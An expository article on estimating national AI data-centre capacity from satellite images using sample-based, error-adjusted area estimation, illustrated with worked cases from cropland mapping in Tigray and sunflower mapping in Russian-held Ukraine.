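# Estimating AI data-centre capacity from satellite images with error-adjusted area estimates

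## What is to be verified, and why borrow a method from farmland surveys

An error-adjusted area estimate is a figure for how much land belongs to some class, such as farmland. It starts from a satellite map and corrects for the map's errors using a random sample of places that people have checked by eye. Survey statisticians use such estimates for regions that nobody can safely visit, including war zones. In principle, a government could use the same procedure to estimate another country's AI computing capacity without relying on that country's word. No published study appears to have tried this.

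Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public inventory of AI data centres, defines each as one or more buildings that are close together, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. This hardware is either graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Companies use the sites to train AI models, experiment on them and run them for customers.

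Two measures describe a site's size: IT power and computing performance. IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts, that the site can supply to its computing equipment. Total power capacity also includes cooling and other overheads. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory in late November 2026 had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power capacity. One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing performance is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

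A data centre with more megawatts does not always have more H100e, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has about a quarter more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 against 824 megawatts), but about a fifth less computing performance (818,000 against 1,019,000 H100e).

### Why agreements turn on compute

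Governments may not sign an agreement about AI unless they can check whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most practical thing to check is compute, meaning the specialised chips and the work they can do. Training an AI model also takes data and algorithms, but these are hard to control because anyone can copy them. Chips are physical objects, and nobody can develop or run AI without computing hardware.

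Many proposed rules therefore set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set such thresholds. These four would prohibit training runs that use more than a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. Two would also cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other at 10²⁰, or roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion.

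Capacity matters to these rules because it determines how soon a site could break them. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest site in Epoch AI's inventory at 1,475,000 H100e, would perform 10²⁷ operations in about four days at its full rated speed. A site with 10,000 H100e would need about 19 months to do the same, but only six days to reach 10²⁵. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they would take longer. A capacity figure therefore indicates the most a country or company could do with its chips, but not what it is doing with them.

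A standing objection to verifying compute is that better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires, so a threshold that is adequate today has to come down later, and smaller sites start to matter. In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out Anthropic's principles for AI legislation, while OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure instead of compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

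Compute is still part of the discussion. Earlier that month Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies log all the GPU-hours they use and disclose the share that goes to each kind of work. In their example, a company that slows down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. Such percentages mean little if the company has left some of its chips out of the log, and an outside estimate of its total capacity could help detect the omission. This check would work better for a country than for a company, because satellite images seldom show who is renting the chips inside a building.

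### What satellites are expected to do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the options, described ten methods and sorted them by whose cooperation each one needs. Inspections need the consent of the suspected state, and automatic location reports from chips need rules about how manufacturers build them. Remote sensing (observation from satellites and aircraft), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need nobody's consent. Wasil and colleagues hoped that satellites would reveal undeclared data centres through visible cooling equipment and heat in infrared images. Their precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. They also distinguished unauthorised data centres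 from unauthorised training runs, which matters here because images show the buildings but almost nothing about the computations.

Other writers have expected less from satellite imagery. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred to track chips from the factory onwards "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Few firms make advanced chips, which makes the supply chain practical to monitor. Covert sites may be hard to find, and new training techniques could allow many small sites to work together as one large one. Harack and colleagues also gave satellite imagery a modest role, saying it can help a state understand the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power infrastructure.

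Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nonetheless include satellite surveillance. They judged that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of hospitals and hotels. They acknowledged that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis. If it is right, a cap of 5,000 H100e would be below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

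*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 2026, is the most detailed account of what the images show. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, found that satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. The author writes that automated detection "remains primarily conceptual at present".

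Nearly all of this literature is about whether satellites can be used to find a particular facility. Estimating a statistical total is less demanding, because the computer-made map can miss buildings or mistake warehouses for data centres as long as people who look closely at a random sample of places can tell the difference. Their checks show how often the map is wrong, and the total can be corrected accordingly. The method cannot correct for data centres that the people checking the sample also fail to recognise, so hidden sites need separate treatment.

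### Total, growth and the single site

A verifier may want to know a region's total capacity, how fast that capacity is growing, or whether a named site complies with a rule. The total matters if an agreement caps national compute, or if a government has declared a figure that others doubt. The growth rate matters if the parties have promised to slow it. Compliance matters where a permit or treaty limits what may be built at the site.

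Published work with satellite images has mostly dealt with named sites. FAS followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. Both investigations closely examined a single chosen site, so random sampling would not have helped.

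An area estimator gives the total for a region and, when analysts repeat it for a second date, the change in that total. It cannot verify a particular site, because the sample measures how often the map is wrong but locates errors only at the sampled places. A total that matches the declared one also does not prove that every site is lawful. If a country declares 20,000 megawatts and an estimate confirms this to within 10%, the 2,000 megawatts of uncertainty could include a site larger than Colossus 2, which has 1,246 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten count the search for hidden capacity as successful only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown, which an estimate of a total cannot show.

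### Pixels, classifiers and the farmland method

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and its resolution is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. FAS defines high resolution as anything better than one metre, and puts the minimum for identifying the equipment around a data centre at 50 centimetres. Koopmanschap and Barten give the footprint of a 10,000-H100e facility as about 2,000 square metres. A facility of that size fills 8,000 pixels at 50 centimetres and 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to show that something is there.

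Commercial prices for sharper images range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS, so a single view of a region of 50,000 square kilometres would cost at least $750,000. This favours having a computer map the whole region from free, coarse images while people examine sharper images of a few hundred places. The computer uses a classifier, a program that assigns each pixel or building to a class, such as "crop" or "not crop".

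Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation*. They studied Tigray, a region of that size in northern Ethiopia, during a war in which fighting and blockades had largely closed it to surveyors. The team trained a classifier on about 100,000 labelled examples, some 5,000 of them from Tigray, and used it to label every 10-metre pixel in the region from a year of satellite readings. Adding up the crop pixels would have included the classifier's mistakes in the total, with no indication of how large they were. So people examined a random sample of points in sharper images and judged whether each was cropland. Comparing their judgements with the map showed how much cropland it had missed and how much other land it had wrongly marked as cropland. The team used both error rates to correct the total and calculate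 a margin of error. They estimated that 1,132,000 hectares (±133,000) were cultivated in 2020, before the war, and 1,217,000 hectares (±132,000) in 2021. They concluded that farmers had largely kept up cultivation, though these regional totals do not show whether any particular farmer did.

### How people count data centres now

Nobody tracks data centres this way at present. Epoch AI works site by site. It learns of data centres from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and sometimes finds one by chance in satellite images while looking for another. It then studies images, permits and company statements for each site, and estimates the site's power partly from the visible cooling equipment. When its inventory opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gave 86 sites and 44%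 in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimated share was 46%.

An inventory is the right tool for a named site, and probably better than any survey, but it is weaker on totals. Epoch AI's 46% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and Epoch AI derives the share from chip sales data, not from a search of the ground. If the same share held for power, the inventory's 15.7 gigawatts would imply a world total of about 34 gigawatts, with a range of 20 to 52, but a party to an agreement needs a figure for one country. Sites below 100 megawatts are a known gap, and Epoch AI notes that together they could provide a significant amount of compute.

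Growth is even harder to estimate from a list. The number of sites in the inventory rose from 13 to 99 between November 2025 and November 2026, partly because companies built more and partly because Epoch AI searched more thoroughly and in more places. Readers cannot tell from the count alone how much each contributed to the increase.

Academic work in 2026 also starts from known data centres. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses satellite and aerial images to confirm the location and floor area of facilities already on a list. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) comes closest to a regional survey. It divides the country into hexagons and sorts those with known data centres by their power demand. It classifies 40 hexagons as hyperscale (the largest class of data centre), 151 as not hyperscale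 and 3 as uncertain, and describes the result as a "conservative lower bound". Neither study randomly samples places with no recorded data centre, so neither can estimate how much its list leaves out.

In August 2021 a team of geographers managed to survey 161 fields in Tigray, mostly within a few hundred metres of a main road. Their observations were accurate and useful, but nobody could have scaled them up to a total for the whole region, because fields near roads may differ from the rest. Lists of data centres that reach the news have a similar limitation. A random sample would give every part of a country a known chance of selection, including the parts no journalist has written about, and would produce a total with a stated error that a sceptical government could check for itself.

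The obstacle is that data centres are much rarer than fields. About 30% of the 425 random points that Kerner and colleagues used to test their 2020 map fell on cropland. If an analyst scattered as many points across a country to look for data centres, most likely none would land on one.

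## Computing an area estimate that corrects for map errors

The Tigray team avoided pixel counting, which estimates a class's area by adding up the map pixels in that class. This estimate is biased because it includes the classifier's mistakes.

An omission error is a real instance of the class that the map misses, such as a data centre labelled as a warehouse. A commission error is a false alarm, such as a warehouse labelled as a data centre. Omissions lower the count and commissions raise it:

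pixel count = true area − area omitted + area wrongly included

The area counted from a map is right only if the area the map omits equals the area it wrongly includes. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, considers this possible but highly unlikely. More imagery does not correct the error, because a classifier that mistakes 5% of warehouses for data centres will keep doing so over a larger region.

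Even a map with high overall accuracy can give a badly wrong estimate for a rare class. Olofsson gives the example of a region where 98% of the land is stable forest and 2% has lost its trees. A map that labels every pixel as forest is 98% accurate but shows no forest loss. The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose a country has a million buildings, of which 100 are data centres, and a classifier finds all 100 but also flags one in every thousand of the other buildings. The classifier is 99.9% accurate but counts about 1,100 data centres.

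For a long time most researchers ignored the problem. Olofsson describes a review of the land-change papers that two remote-sensing journals published between 2005 and 2010, only a few of which reported the bias and uncertainty of their area estimates. A standard sampling textbook had already included the remedy in 1977, and a 1982 paper had applied it to satellite maps, with a worked example.

### From a map to an estimate

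*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known instructions for correcting a map's total with a checked random sample. Analysts first divide the region into strata, usually one for each map class, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one stratum. Each stratum i has a weight, Wᵢ, which is its share of the region's area and is known exactly from counting the map's pixels.

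They then draw a random sample of nᵢ pixels from each stratum i. The sampling rate can differ between strata, so they can check a large part of a small stratum and a tiny part of a large one. This lets them sample enough pixels from rare classes, which evenly scattered points would almost never hit. Reviewers give each sampled pixel a reference label, which is the best available judgement of what is really there. An error matrix compares the map classes with these labels. Its entry nᵢⱼ is the number of sampled pixels with map class i and reference label j.

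Within stratum i, the fraction nᵢⱼ/nᵢ estimates how much of that stratum really belongs to class j. The estimate for the whole region is the weighted sum of these fractions:

share of class j = Σᵢ Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

Multiplying this share by the region's total area gives the estimate in hectares. The standard error of the share, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth that comes from sampling alone, is

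standard error = √( Σᵢ Wᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) ), where pᵢ = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero when every point in a stratum gets the same answer and largest when the points split evenly. The analysts also multiply the standard error by the total area. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

*Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, eds., 2025) recommends the term "sample-based" instead of "error-adjusted" and notes that the total comes from the reference labels, while the map supplies only the strata and their weights. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), the body through which space agencies coordinate, endorsed this protocol in November 2025. The name "error-adjusted" suggests that analysts start from the map's total and correct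 it. That method is equivalent, since adding the estimated omissions to the pixel count and subtracting the estimated commissions gives exactly the weighted sum above.

### Sunflowers in Russian-held Ukraine

Qadir, Wagner and colleagues estimated how much sunflower Ukraine planted in 2023 in *Crop Statistics using Weighted Area Estimators*, a worked case in a United Nations handbook that includes the weights, sample sizes and results. Martial law had suspended farms' duty to report their crops, and no agricultural statistics came out of the Russian-held areas.

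Their map relies on the way sunflower heads stay facing east after blooming. This points them towards Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites on their morning pass, so they return a stronger signal than maize or soybeans. The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (here 300), on 42 measures of the radar signal. To estimate the sunflower area, they divided each side of the front line into three strata: land mapped as sunflower, other cropland, and land that is not cropland. They sampled 500 pixels of 20 by 20 metres on each side, a total of 40 hectares in a country of about 60 million hectares. At least two people independently labelled each sampled pixel from radar and optical images, and they were to settle disagreements by discussion.

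The table shows the calculation for the Russian-held side. Qadir and colleagues publish shares of area but not counts of points, so the table's sunflower point counts are inferred from those shares.

| Stratum on the map | Weight | Points checked | Points that were sunflower | Contribution to the share | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | 0.056 | 200 | 199 | 0.0557 | 0.2% |
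| Other cropland | 0.546 | 200 | 5 | 0.0137 | 99.8% |
| Not cropland | 0.398 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole region | 1.000 | 500 | 204 | 0.0694 | 100% |

Of the 500 points, 204 were sunflower, or 41%. This overstates sunflower's share of the region, because the team deliberately sampled mapped sunflower far more densely than the rest. Applying the weights lowers the share to 6.9%. The region covers about 10.7 million hectares, so the estimated sunflower area is 0.74 million hectares. Pixel counting gives 0.60 million, about a fifth less.

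The standard error of the share is 0.0060, or about 0.065 million hectares, which agrees with the published 0.06 million. Almost all of it comes from the five missed points in the second stratum. Each sample point there represents 0.546/200 of the region, or about 29,000 hectares, while a point in the sunflower stratum represents only 3,000. Another random sample of the same size could easily have included three or seven missed points, and a difference of two points changes the total by nearly 60,000 hectares. Olofsson describes the same problem in studies of tropical deforestation, where a few cleared spots inside a huge stratum of mapped forest can dominate the uncertainty.

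The team therefore placed many of its points where they did little to reduce the standard error. If it had moved 100 of the 200 points from mapped sunflower to other cropland, the standard error would have fallen from 0.065 to about 0.053 million hectares with no extra labelling.

The 95% interval from the formula runs from about 0.62 to 0.87 million hectares, so the pixel count lies just below it. But the interval is based on only five points, so making it symmetrical is a rough approximation. An exact calculation for five points in 200 gives a range of 0.8% to 5.7% for the true rate, which would put the sunflower area between 0.64 and 0.93 million hectares. Tyukavina and colleagues list the choice of interval method as an open research question.

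The formula has a more serious weakness in the third stratum, where none of the 100 sample points was sunflower and the uncertainty is therefore calculated as zero. If 3% of the stratum were sunflower, which is nearly 130,000 hectares, a sample of 100 points would still miss all of it about one time in twenty. This is only a theoretical worry for farmland, since sunflower fields are seldom found inside forests and towns. But for a class as rare as data centres, the most likely result is a sample with no hits in the largest stratum, and the formula would then greatly understate the uncertainty.

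### User's and producer's accuracy

The same sample also measures how good the map is. Here is the Russian-held error matrix in millions of hectares, with the second and third strata merged:

| | Really sunflower | Really something else | Total on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as sunflower | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.599 |
| Mapped as something else | 0.146 | 9.955 | 10.101 |
| Estimated true total | 0.742 | 9.958 | 10.7 |

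User's accuracy, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of the area mapped as a class that really is that class. For sunflower, it is 0.596/0.599 (from the top row), or more than 99%. Producer's accuracy, which they call recall, is the share of a class's true area that is mapped as that class. For sunflower, it is 0.596/0.742 (from the first column), or 80%. The map therefore had almost no false positives for sunflower but missed a fifth of the crop.

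Dividing producer's accuracy by user's accuracy gives the ratio of the pixel count to the estimated true area. In the Russian-held case this is 0.80/0.995, or about 0.8, which matches the ratio of 0.60 million hectares to 0.74 million. A pixel count can therefore be nearly right even on a poor map, if the two accuracies are similar. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, tested a map of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon that had a producer's accuracy of 69% and a user's accuracy of 71%. About three in ten of the pixels it marked as deforested were wrong, yet its total area fell inside the confidence intervals from the checked sample. They note that nobody could have known this without the sample.

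For government-held Ukraine, the error-adjusted estimate was 5.99 million hectares, with a standard error of 0.25 million, and the pixel count was 5.67 million. The count is 5% below the estimate but within its 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.5 to 6.5 million hectares, so the sample does not establish that the count was wrong.

The relative standard error was about 4% on the Government-held side and 8% on the Russian-held side. Qadir and colleagues link the difference to the map's lower accuracy in the Russian-held areas, where producer's accuracy was 80%, compared with 91% on the Government-held side. Yet their figures imply that, on each side, the checkers found sunflower the map had missed at about five of the 200 points in other cropland. The main difference was that mapped sunflower covered 11.5% of the Government-held area but only 5.6% of the Russian-held area, so a similar rate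 of misses made up a larger share of the Russian-held total.

The percentage margin of error is wider for rarer classes. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues give an invented example in which a map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation, 2% of the region. Checking about 640 points raises the estimate to 21,158 hectares, with a 95% margin of ±6,158 hectares, or 29%. The margins for sunflower are about 8% and 16%, with slightly fewer points. Data centres occupy far less than 2% of any country, so a verifier who used the same design with a similar number of points should expect a much wider percentage margin.

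### Why a poor map widens the interval without shifting the estimate

The checked points in a stratum are a random sample of it, so the proportion of them in the class equals, on average, the proportion of the whole stratum in the class. This holds even if the analysts drew the strata badly. Since the weights are exact, the weighted sum of these proportions is also right on average. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its results would average out to the true value over all the samples the analysts might have drawn, although any single result can be well off.

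A better map makes the estimate more precise by dividing the land into strata that are each almost entirely one class, which makes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) small. In the Russian-held example, suppose the true area is 0.74 million hectares and the classifier had found only half of it, with no false alarms. The pixel count would drop to 0.37 million hectares. The sample-based estimate would still average 0.74 million, but its standard error would rise from 0.065 million to about 0.10 million. With no map, 500 random points would give a standard error of about 0.12 million, and the team would have needed nearly 1,800 to match the real map's precision.

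Lower map accuracy generally raises the variance of the area estimator but does not bias it, according to Qadir and colleagues, who cite Skakun (2025), *The Impact of Map Accuracy on Area Estimation with Remotely Sensed Data*. They used an equation from that paper to calculate how many sample points they needed, given the map's accuracy. Adebayo, Nakalembe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing satellite-based cropland area estimation through integrated map accuracy assessment*, combine accuracy assessment with sample design for cropland in six African countries.

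This property matters more for verification than for farm statistics. A government that doubts the result need only examine how the other side drew and labelled the sample. It can treat the map as an arbitrary way of dividing up the country, so it does not have to trust the classifier or know how it works.

### The conditions

This guarantee depends on the sample, the frame and the reference labels. The sample must be a probability sample, which means that every unit in the region has a nonzero chance of selection and the analysts know that chance for each unit they select. A set of places chosen because they are easy to reach or already known does not qualify. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues add that if cloud or missing images prevent analysts from labelling a place, its chance of selection is effectively zero, and they ask analysts to report how much of the sample or region this affects.

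The sampling frame, the list or map from which analysts draw the sample, has to be complete. A grid of pixels covers a whole country by design, but a register of buildings may omit some data centres. Those data centres cannot be included in the sample or the total, however many points the analysts check.

The reference labels also have to be correct, because errors in them carry over into the area estimate and a larger sample doesn't remove them. In the Ukrainian case, the checkers used some of the same radar data as the classifier, so both could have mislabelled a sunflower field with an unusual signal.

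Tyukavina and colleagues turn these conditions into practical rules. They advise planning the check before making the map and reserving about a third of the budget for it. The people who label the sample should preferably not have made the map, and they should not see the map's label for the place they are judging. Analysts should publish the error matrix as shares of area, give standard errors for every accuracy figure, and report any departure from the sampling plan. They should also release the label and underlying image for each sampled place, but can omit the coordinates if the exact locations are confidential. A suspicious government could then relabel the sample itself, although without coordinates it could not confirm that the images show the randomly selected places.

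The protocol allows training examples for the classifier to come from anywhere and requires only the sample used to check the map to be random. An inventory such as Epoch AI's could therefore supply training examples, but it cannot serve as the sample used to correct the total.

The formulas above also assume that all units are the same size, which is true of pixels but not of buildings. *Practical global sampling methods for estimating area and map accuracy* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) provides versions for units of unequal size. According to its abstract, analysts can now produce several versions of a map within days by changing the classifier's settings. With pixel counting, a government could pick the version whose total suited it. If the estimate came from a properly drawn and labelled sample, changing the map would alter the width of the interval, but the estimate would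 still be right on average.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, approaches the same problem from machine learning. It begins with the classifier's predictions for the whole region and subtracts the average error that a random sample reveals:

estimate = average prediction over the region − average of (prediction − reference label) over the sample

For a large map and a simple random sample of n points, the standard error is approximately √(Var(prediction − reference label)/n). If sunflower is coded as 1 and anything else as 0, the averages are shares of area. A weighted version of the estimator handles stratified samples. On the Russian-held data, it adds 0.0134, the estimated average amount by which the map is too low, to the mapped share of 0.056. The result is 0.0694, the same as the stratified estimator gives.

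Lu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of maize in Iowa, where the true share was 35% and they checked 100 points at a time. When they added random noise to an accurate map, the intervals widened but stayed centred on 35%. With a map that was 96% accurate, 100 points gave as precise an estimate as nearly 600 points without a map, but at 73% accuracy they matched only about 120. When they instead systematically removed maize from the map, the share calculated by counting pixels fell to 21%, even though the map was still 86% accurate. The corrected estimate did not change.

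The paper compares prediction-powered inference with the post-stratified estimator, which applies the formulas above to a simple random sample and uses the map classes only at the analysis stage. The results were nearly identical, and the paper shows mathematically why this happens with large maps. In the Amazon test, both methods made 1,386 checked points as precise as a little under twice as many would be without the map. Stratifying before sampling raised the factor to about 2.4, with or without prediction-powered inference. For estimating an area, prediction-powered inference therefore adds little, and a good choice of strata matters more. For averages and totals, it is also the same as a model-assisted estimator that survey statisticians already used.

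This method is more useful for quantities other than area. The prediction and the reference value can be any numerical quantity, including power in megawatts. Suppose software attributes a total of 5,000 megawatts to 1,000 candidate buildings, and close study of 100 chosen at random shows that it overstates power by an average of 0.4 megawatts per building. The corrected total is 4,600 megawatts. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, the standard error of that total is about 300 megawatts. Olofsson notes that estimators of this form tend to be more precise than stratified ones when the checked values are continuous. In a study cited by Tyukavina and colleagues, Pickering and colleagues used a closely related regression method, guided by a coarser map, to cut the standard error for wheat area in Punjab, Pakistan, from 9.0% to 3.6%.

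If the verifier calculated in megawatts, they would not need to convert total floor area into power. But someone would have to establish the true power of each of the 100 sampled buildings, which is much harder than deciding whether a pixel contains sunflowers.

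## How the method was used in war zones without ground access

The Tigray War began on 3 November 2020, during the harvest, and by early 2021 aid agencies feared that farmers would be unable to plant the next crop. Kerner and colleagues wanted to give the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an American government service, an early indication of whether cultivation had collapsed. They compared cropland in 2020 and 2021, counting land as cropland if farmers had sown it and could harvest it within 12 months, which excludes pasture and permanent crops.

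### Mapping the change

The classifier was a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences. For each pixel, it took a year of monthly optical and radar measurements, plus elevation and slope. The order of the months matters because a planted field is dark brown after ploughing, green during the rains and brown again at harvest. Most of the training examples came from outside Tigray, so the network had two sets of output layers, one for local examples and one for the rest.

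The team trained a separate model for each year and overlaid the two maps, which put every pixel into one of four classes: stable cropland, stable non-cropland, gain or loss. Training a classifier to recognise change directly would have required a large set of labelled changes, which nobody had. But when maps are overlaid, a mistake in either year looks like a change. Kerner, Zvonkov and colleagues calculated in an earlier presentation of the project, *Earth Observations and Machine Learning for Planted Area Estimation in Inaccessible Regions*, that two maps with 80% accuracy would produce a change map with about 64% accuracy.

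Ready-made maps would not have solved this. The team tested eight against its own labelled points. The best performed about as well as the team's map for 2020 but clearly worse for 2021, and the weakest showed only 27% of the cropland in 2020.

### Checking 799 points

The four change classes served as strata. Kerner and colleagues reserved 100 points each for gain and loss, which cover little land, and distributed the rest roughly in proportion to mapped area. Their final sample had 799 points, each a pixel of 10 by 10 metres, and covered about 8 hectares of a region of about 5.25 million hectares.

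At least two people independently judged whether each point contained active cropland in 2020 and whether it did in 2021. When they disagreed about either year, a group of experts discussed the images and chose a label. The labellers relied mainly on monthly images with pixels of 3 to 5 metres. They also looked at sharper images, but few of these were taken during the growing season. They looked for straight field edges, dark soil in the ploughing months, even colour within a field and piles of harvested crops. Fallow fields tend to look patchy and change less over the year.

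The table gives the results in thousands of hectares. The mapped areas are inferred from the published accuracy figures.

| Class | Points checked in the mapped class | Area on the map | Estimated true area | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cropland | 131 | about 1,130 | 1,163 ± 130 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Stable non-cropland | 404 | about 3,420 | 3,926 ± 128 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
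| Gain | 134 | about 330 | 115 ± 45 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Loss | 130 | about 340 | 49 ± 30 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Each ± in the table is a 95% margin of error. The earlier presentation labels its margins that way, and the usual formula reproduces the published margins. But in the same paper, the ± beside the user's accuracy of the single-year maps matches one standard error, which is about half as wide.

### A usable estimate from a poor map

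More than nine in ten of the pixels that the map marked as lost cropland were mislabelled. Counting all the marked pixels would have put losses at about 340,000 hectares, more than a quarter of the region's cropland. That estimate would have looked believable, since most of the studies of other wars that Kerner and colleagues review found declines of 15% to 30%.

The published rates imply that about 11 of the 130 points in the mapped-loss stratum were real losses. Analysts chose those points at random, so about 8.5% of the stratum, or 29,000 hectares, was real loss. The other 669 points included about three real losses that the map had put in other classes. The published figures fit two in the stable strata, where each point represents about 8,500 hectares, and one in the gain stratum, where each represents about 2,500. Together these three points add about 20,000 hectares, which brings the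 total to 49,000 without assuming that the map is right.

The producer's accuracy for loss is very uncertain, at 0.59 ± 0.33, because the estimate depends heavily on three points. The map may show anywhere from about a quarter of the real losses to nearly all of them.

The map also did little to narrow the margin of error, since most of the information came from people looking at images. Without a map, 799 randomly placed points would have given a margin of about ±35,000 hectares for loss, compared with the published ±30,000.

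A margin of 61% was enough here because the team wanted to know whether farming had collapsed, though it would be far too wide for many other purposes. A decline of 15% to 30% would have meant losing at least 170,000 hectares, and the upper limit for loss was 79,000 hectares.

The same sample could not give reliable estimates for smaller areas. In the Western zone of Tigray, the estimated loss was 10,000 ± 19,000 hectares, and none of the checked points that the map marked as loss there was a real loss. Kerner and colleagues also estimated losses of 19,000 ± 17,000 hectares within 5 kilometres of recorded fighting and 28,000 ± 23,000 hectares further away, or about 1.4% and 0.7% of the land in each area. They concluded that losses were probably more likely near the fighting, after checking that the smaller sample there did not explain the difference. But the difference is 0.7 percentage points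 with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Two totals for the same year

Land that farmers cultivated in 2020 was either stable cropland or loss. The table's figures for these two classes add up to 1,212,000 hectares, but the headline estimate for 2020 is 1,132,000 ± 133,000 hectares. For 2021, stable cropland and gain add up to 1,278,000 hectares, compared with a headline estimate of 1,217,000 ± 132,000. Both sets of figures use the same points and labels, so they would agree exactly if the team had weighted the points the same way.

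Kerner and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they describe a step that probably caused it. For the headline figures, they compared the labels with the single-year maps, which have only two classes. The cropland class on the 2020 map combines two strata: stable cropland, which has 131 points and covers about 1.13 million hectares, and cropland loss, which has 130 points and covers about 0.34 million. If the calculation gave all 261 points equal weight, the loss stratum would count for about half of the class, although it covers less than a quarter of the class's area. Applying equal weights to point counts reconstructed from the accuracy figures gives roughly 1.1 million hectares for 2020 and 1.2 million for 2021, close to the headline figures. If this is what happened, the sums from the change table are the better estimates.

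The conclusion about Tigray still holds, because both calculations show a slight increase and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error. But in a dispute over a declared total, an 80,000-hectare difference that comes from weighting alone would be easy to challenge.

There is a larger discrepancy between the 799-point sample and the separate sets of points that the team labelled to test the single-year maps, which were scattered at random over Tigray. Cropland made up 30% of these test points in 2020 and 37% in 2021, whereas the estimates from the 799-point sample put it at 22% to 24% of the region. The 2020 map therefore shows too little cropland when compared with the test points, but too much when compared with the 799-point sample.

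Part of this may be due to how the team handled points on which the labellers could not agree. It sent those in the 799-point sample to experts but discarded those in the test set, so the remaining test points were no longer a random sample of the region. Ambiguous land is probably uncultivated more often than land that is easy to classify, so discarding it would raise the apparent share of cropland.

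### When planted and fallow fields look alike

Geographers surveyed 161 fields in eastern and southern Tigray in August 2021. They found that 127 had crops, 20 were fallow and covered in weeds or grass, and 14 had been ploughed and left bare. Kerner and colleagues plotted a year of satellite measurements for each group. Planted and fallow fields looked very similar in every band, but planted fields reached a higher peak of greenness on average. The team therefore removed pixels with unusually low greenness from the cropland class, using the survey to help choose the cut-off.

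In the 3-metre images the labellers used, bare fallow is fairly easy to recognise, but a weedy field can look just like a planted one. The classifier and the people checking it could therefore make the same mistake at the same place, and the error matrix would count this as agreement. The published margins of error don't cover such mistakes. In the earlier presentation, Kerner and colleagues state that their standard errors leave out labelling mistakes, which are very hard to detect without visiting the ground.

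In the survey, 20 of the 147 fields with vegetation were weedy fallow. If that share held across Tigray and the labellers mistook all such land for crops, the 2021 estimate would be about 165,000 hectares too high, which is more than its stated margin of 132,000. The surveyed fields were not a random sample and the labellers surely recognised some of the fallow, so the 165,000 figure is closer to a worst case than a correction to the estimate.

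Fields abandoned during war become overgrown with weeds, so this error would hide the damage that the study was meant to measure. Kerner and colleagues accept that it may partly explain their low estimate of loss. Still, an independent study using farmer interviews and satellite images also found that most farmers had managed to plant, by changing their crops and the timing of their work.

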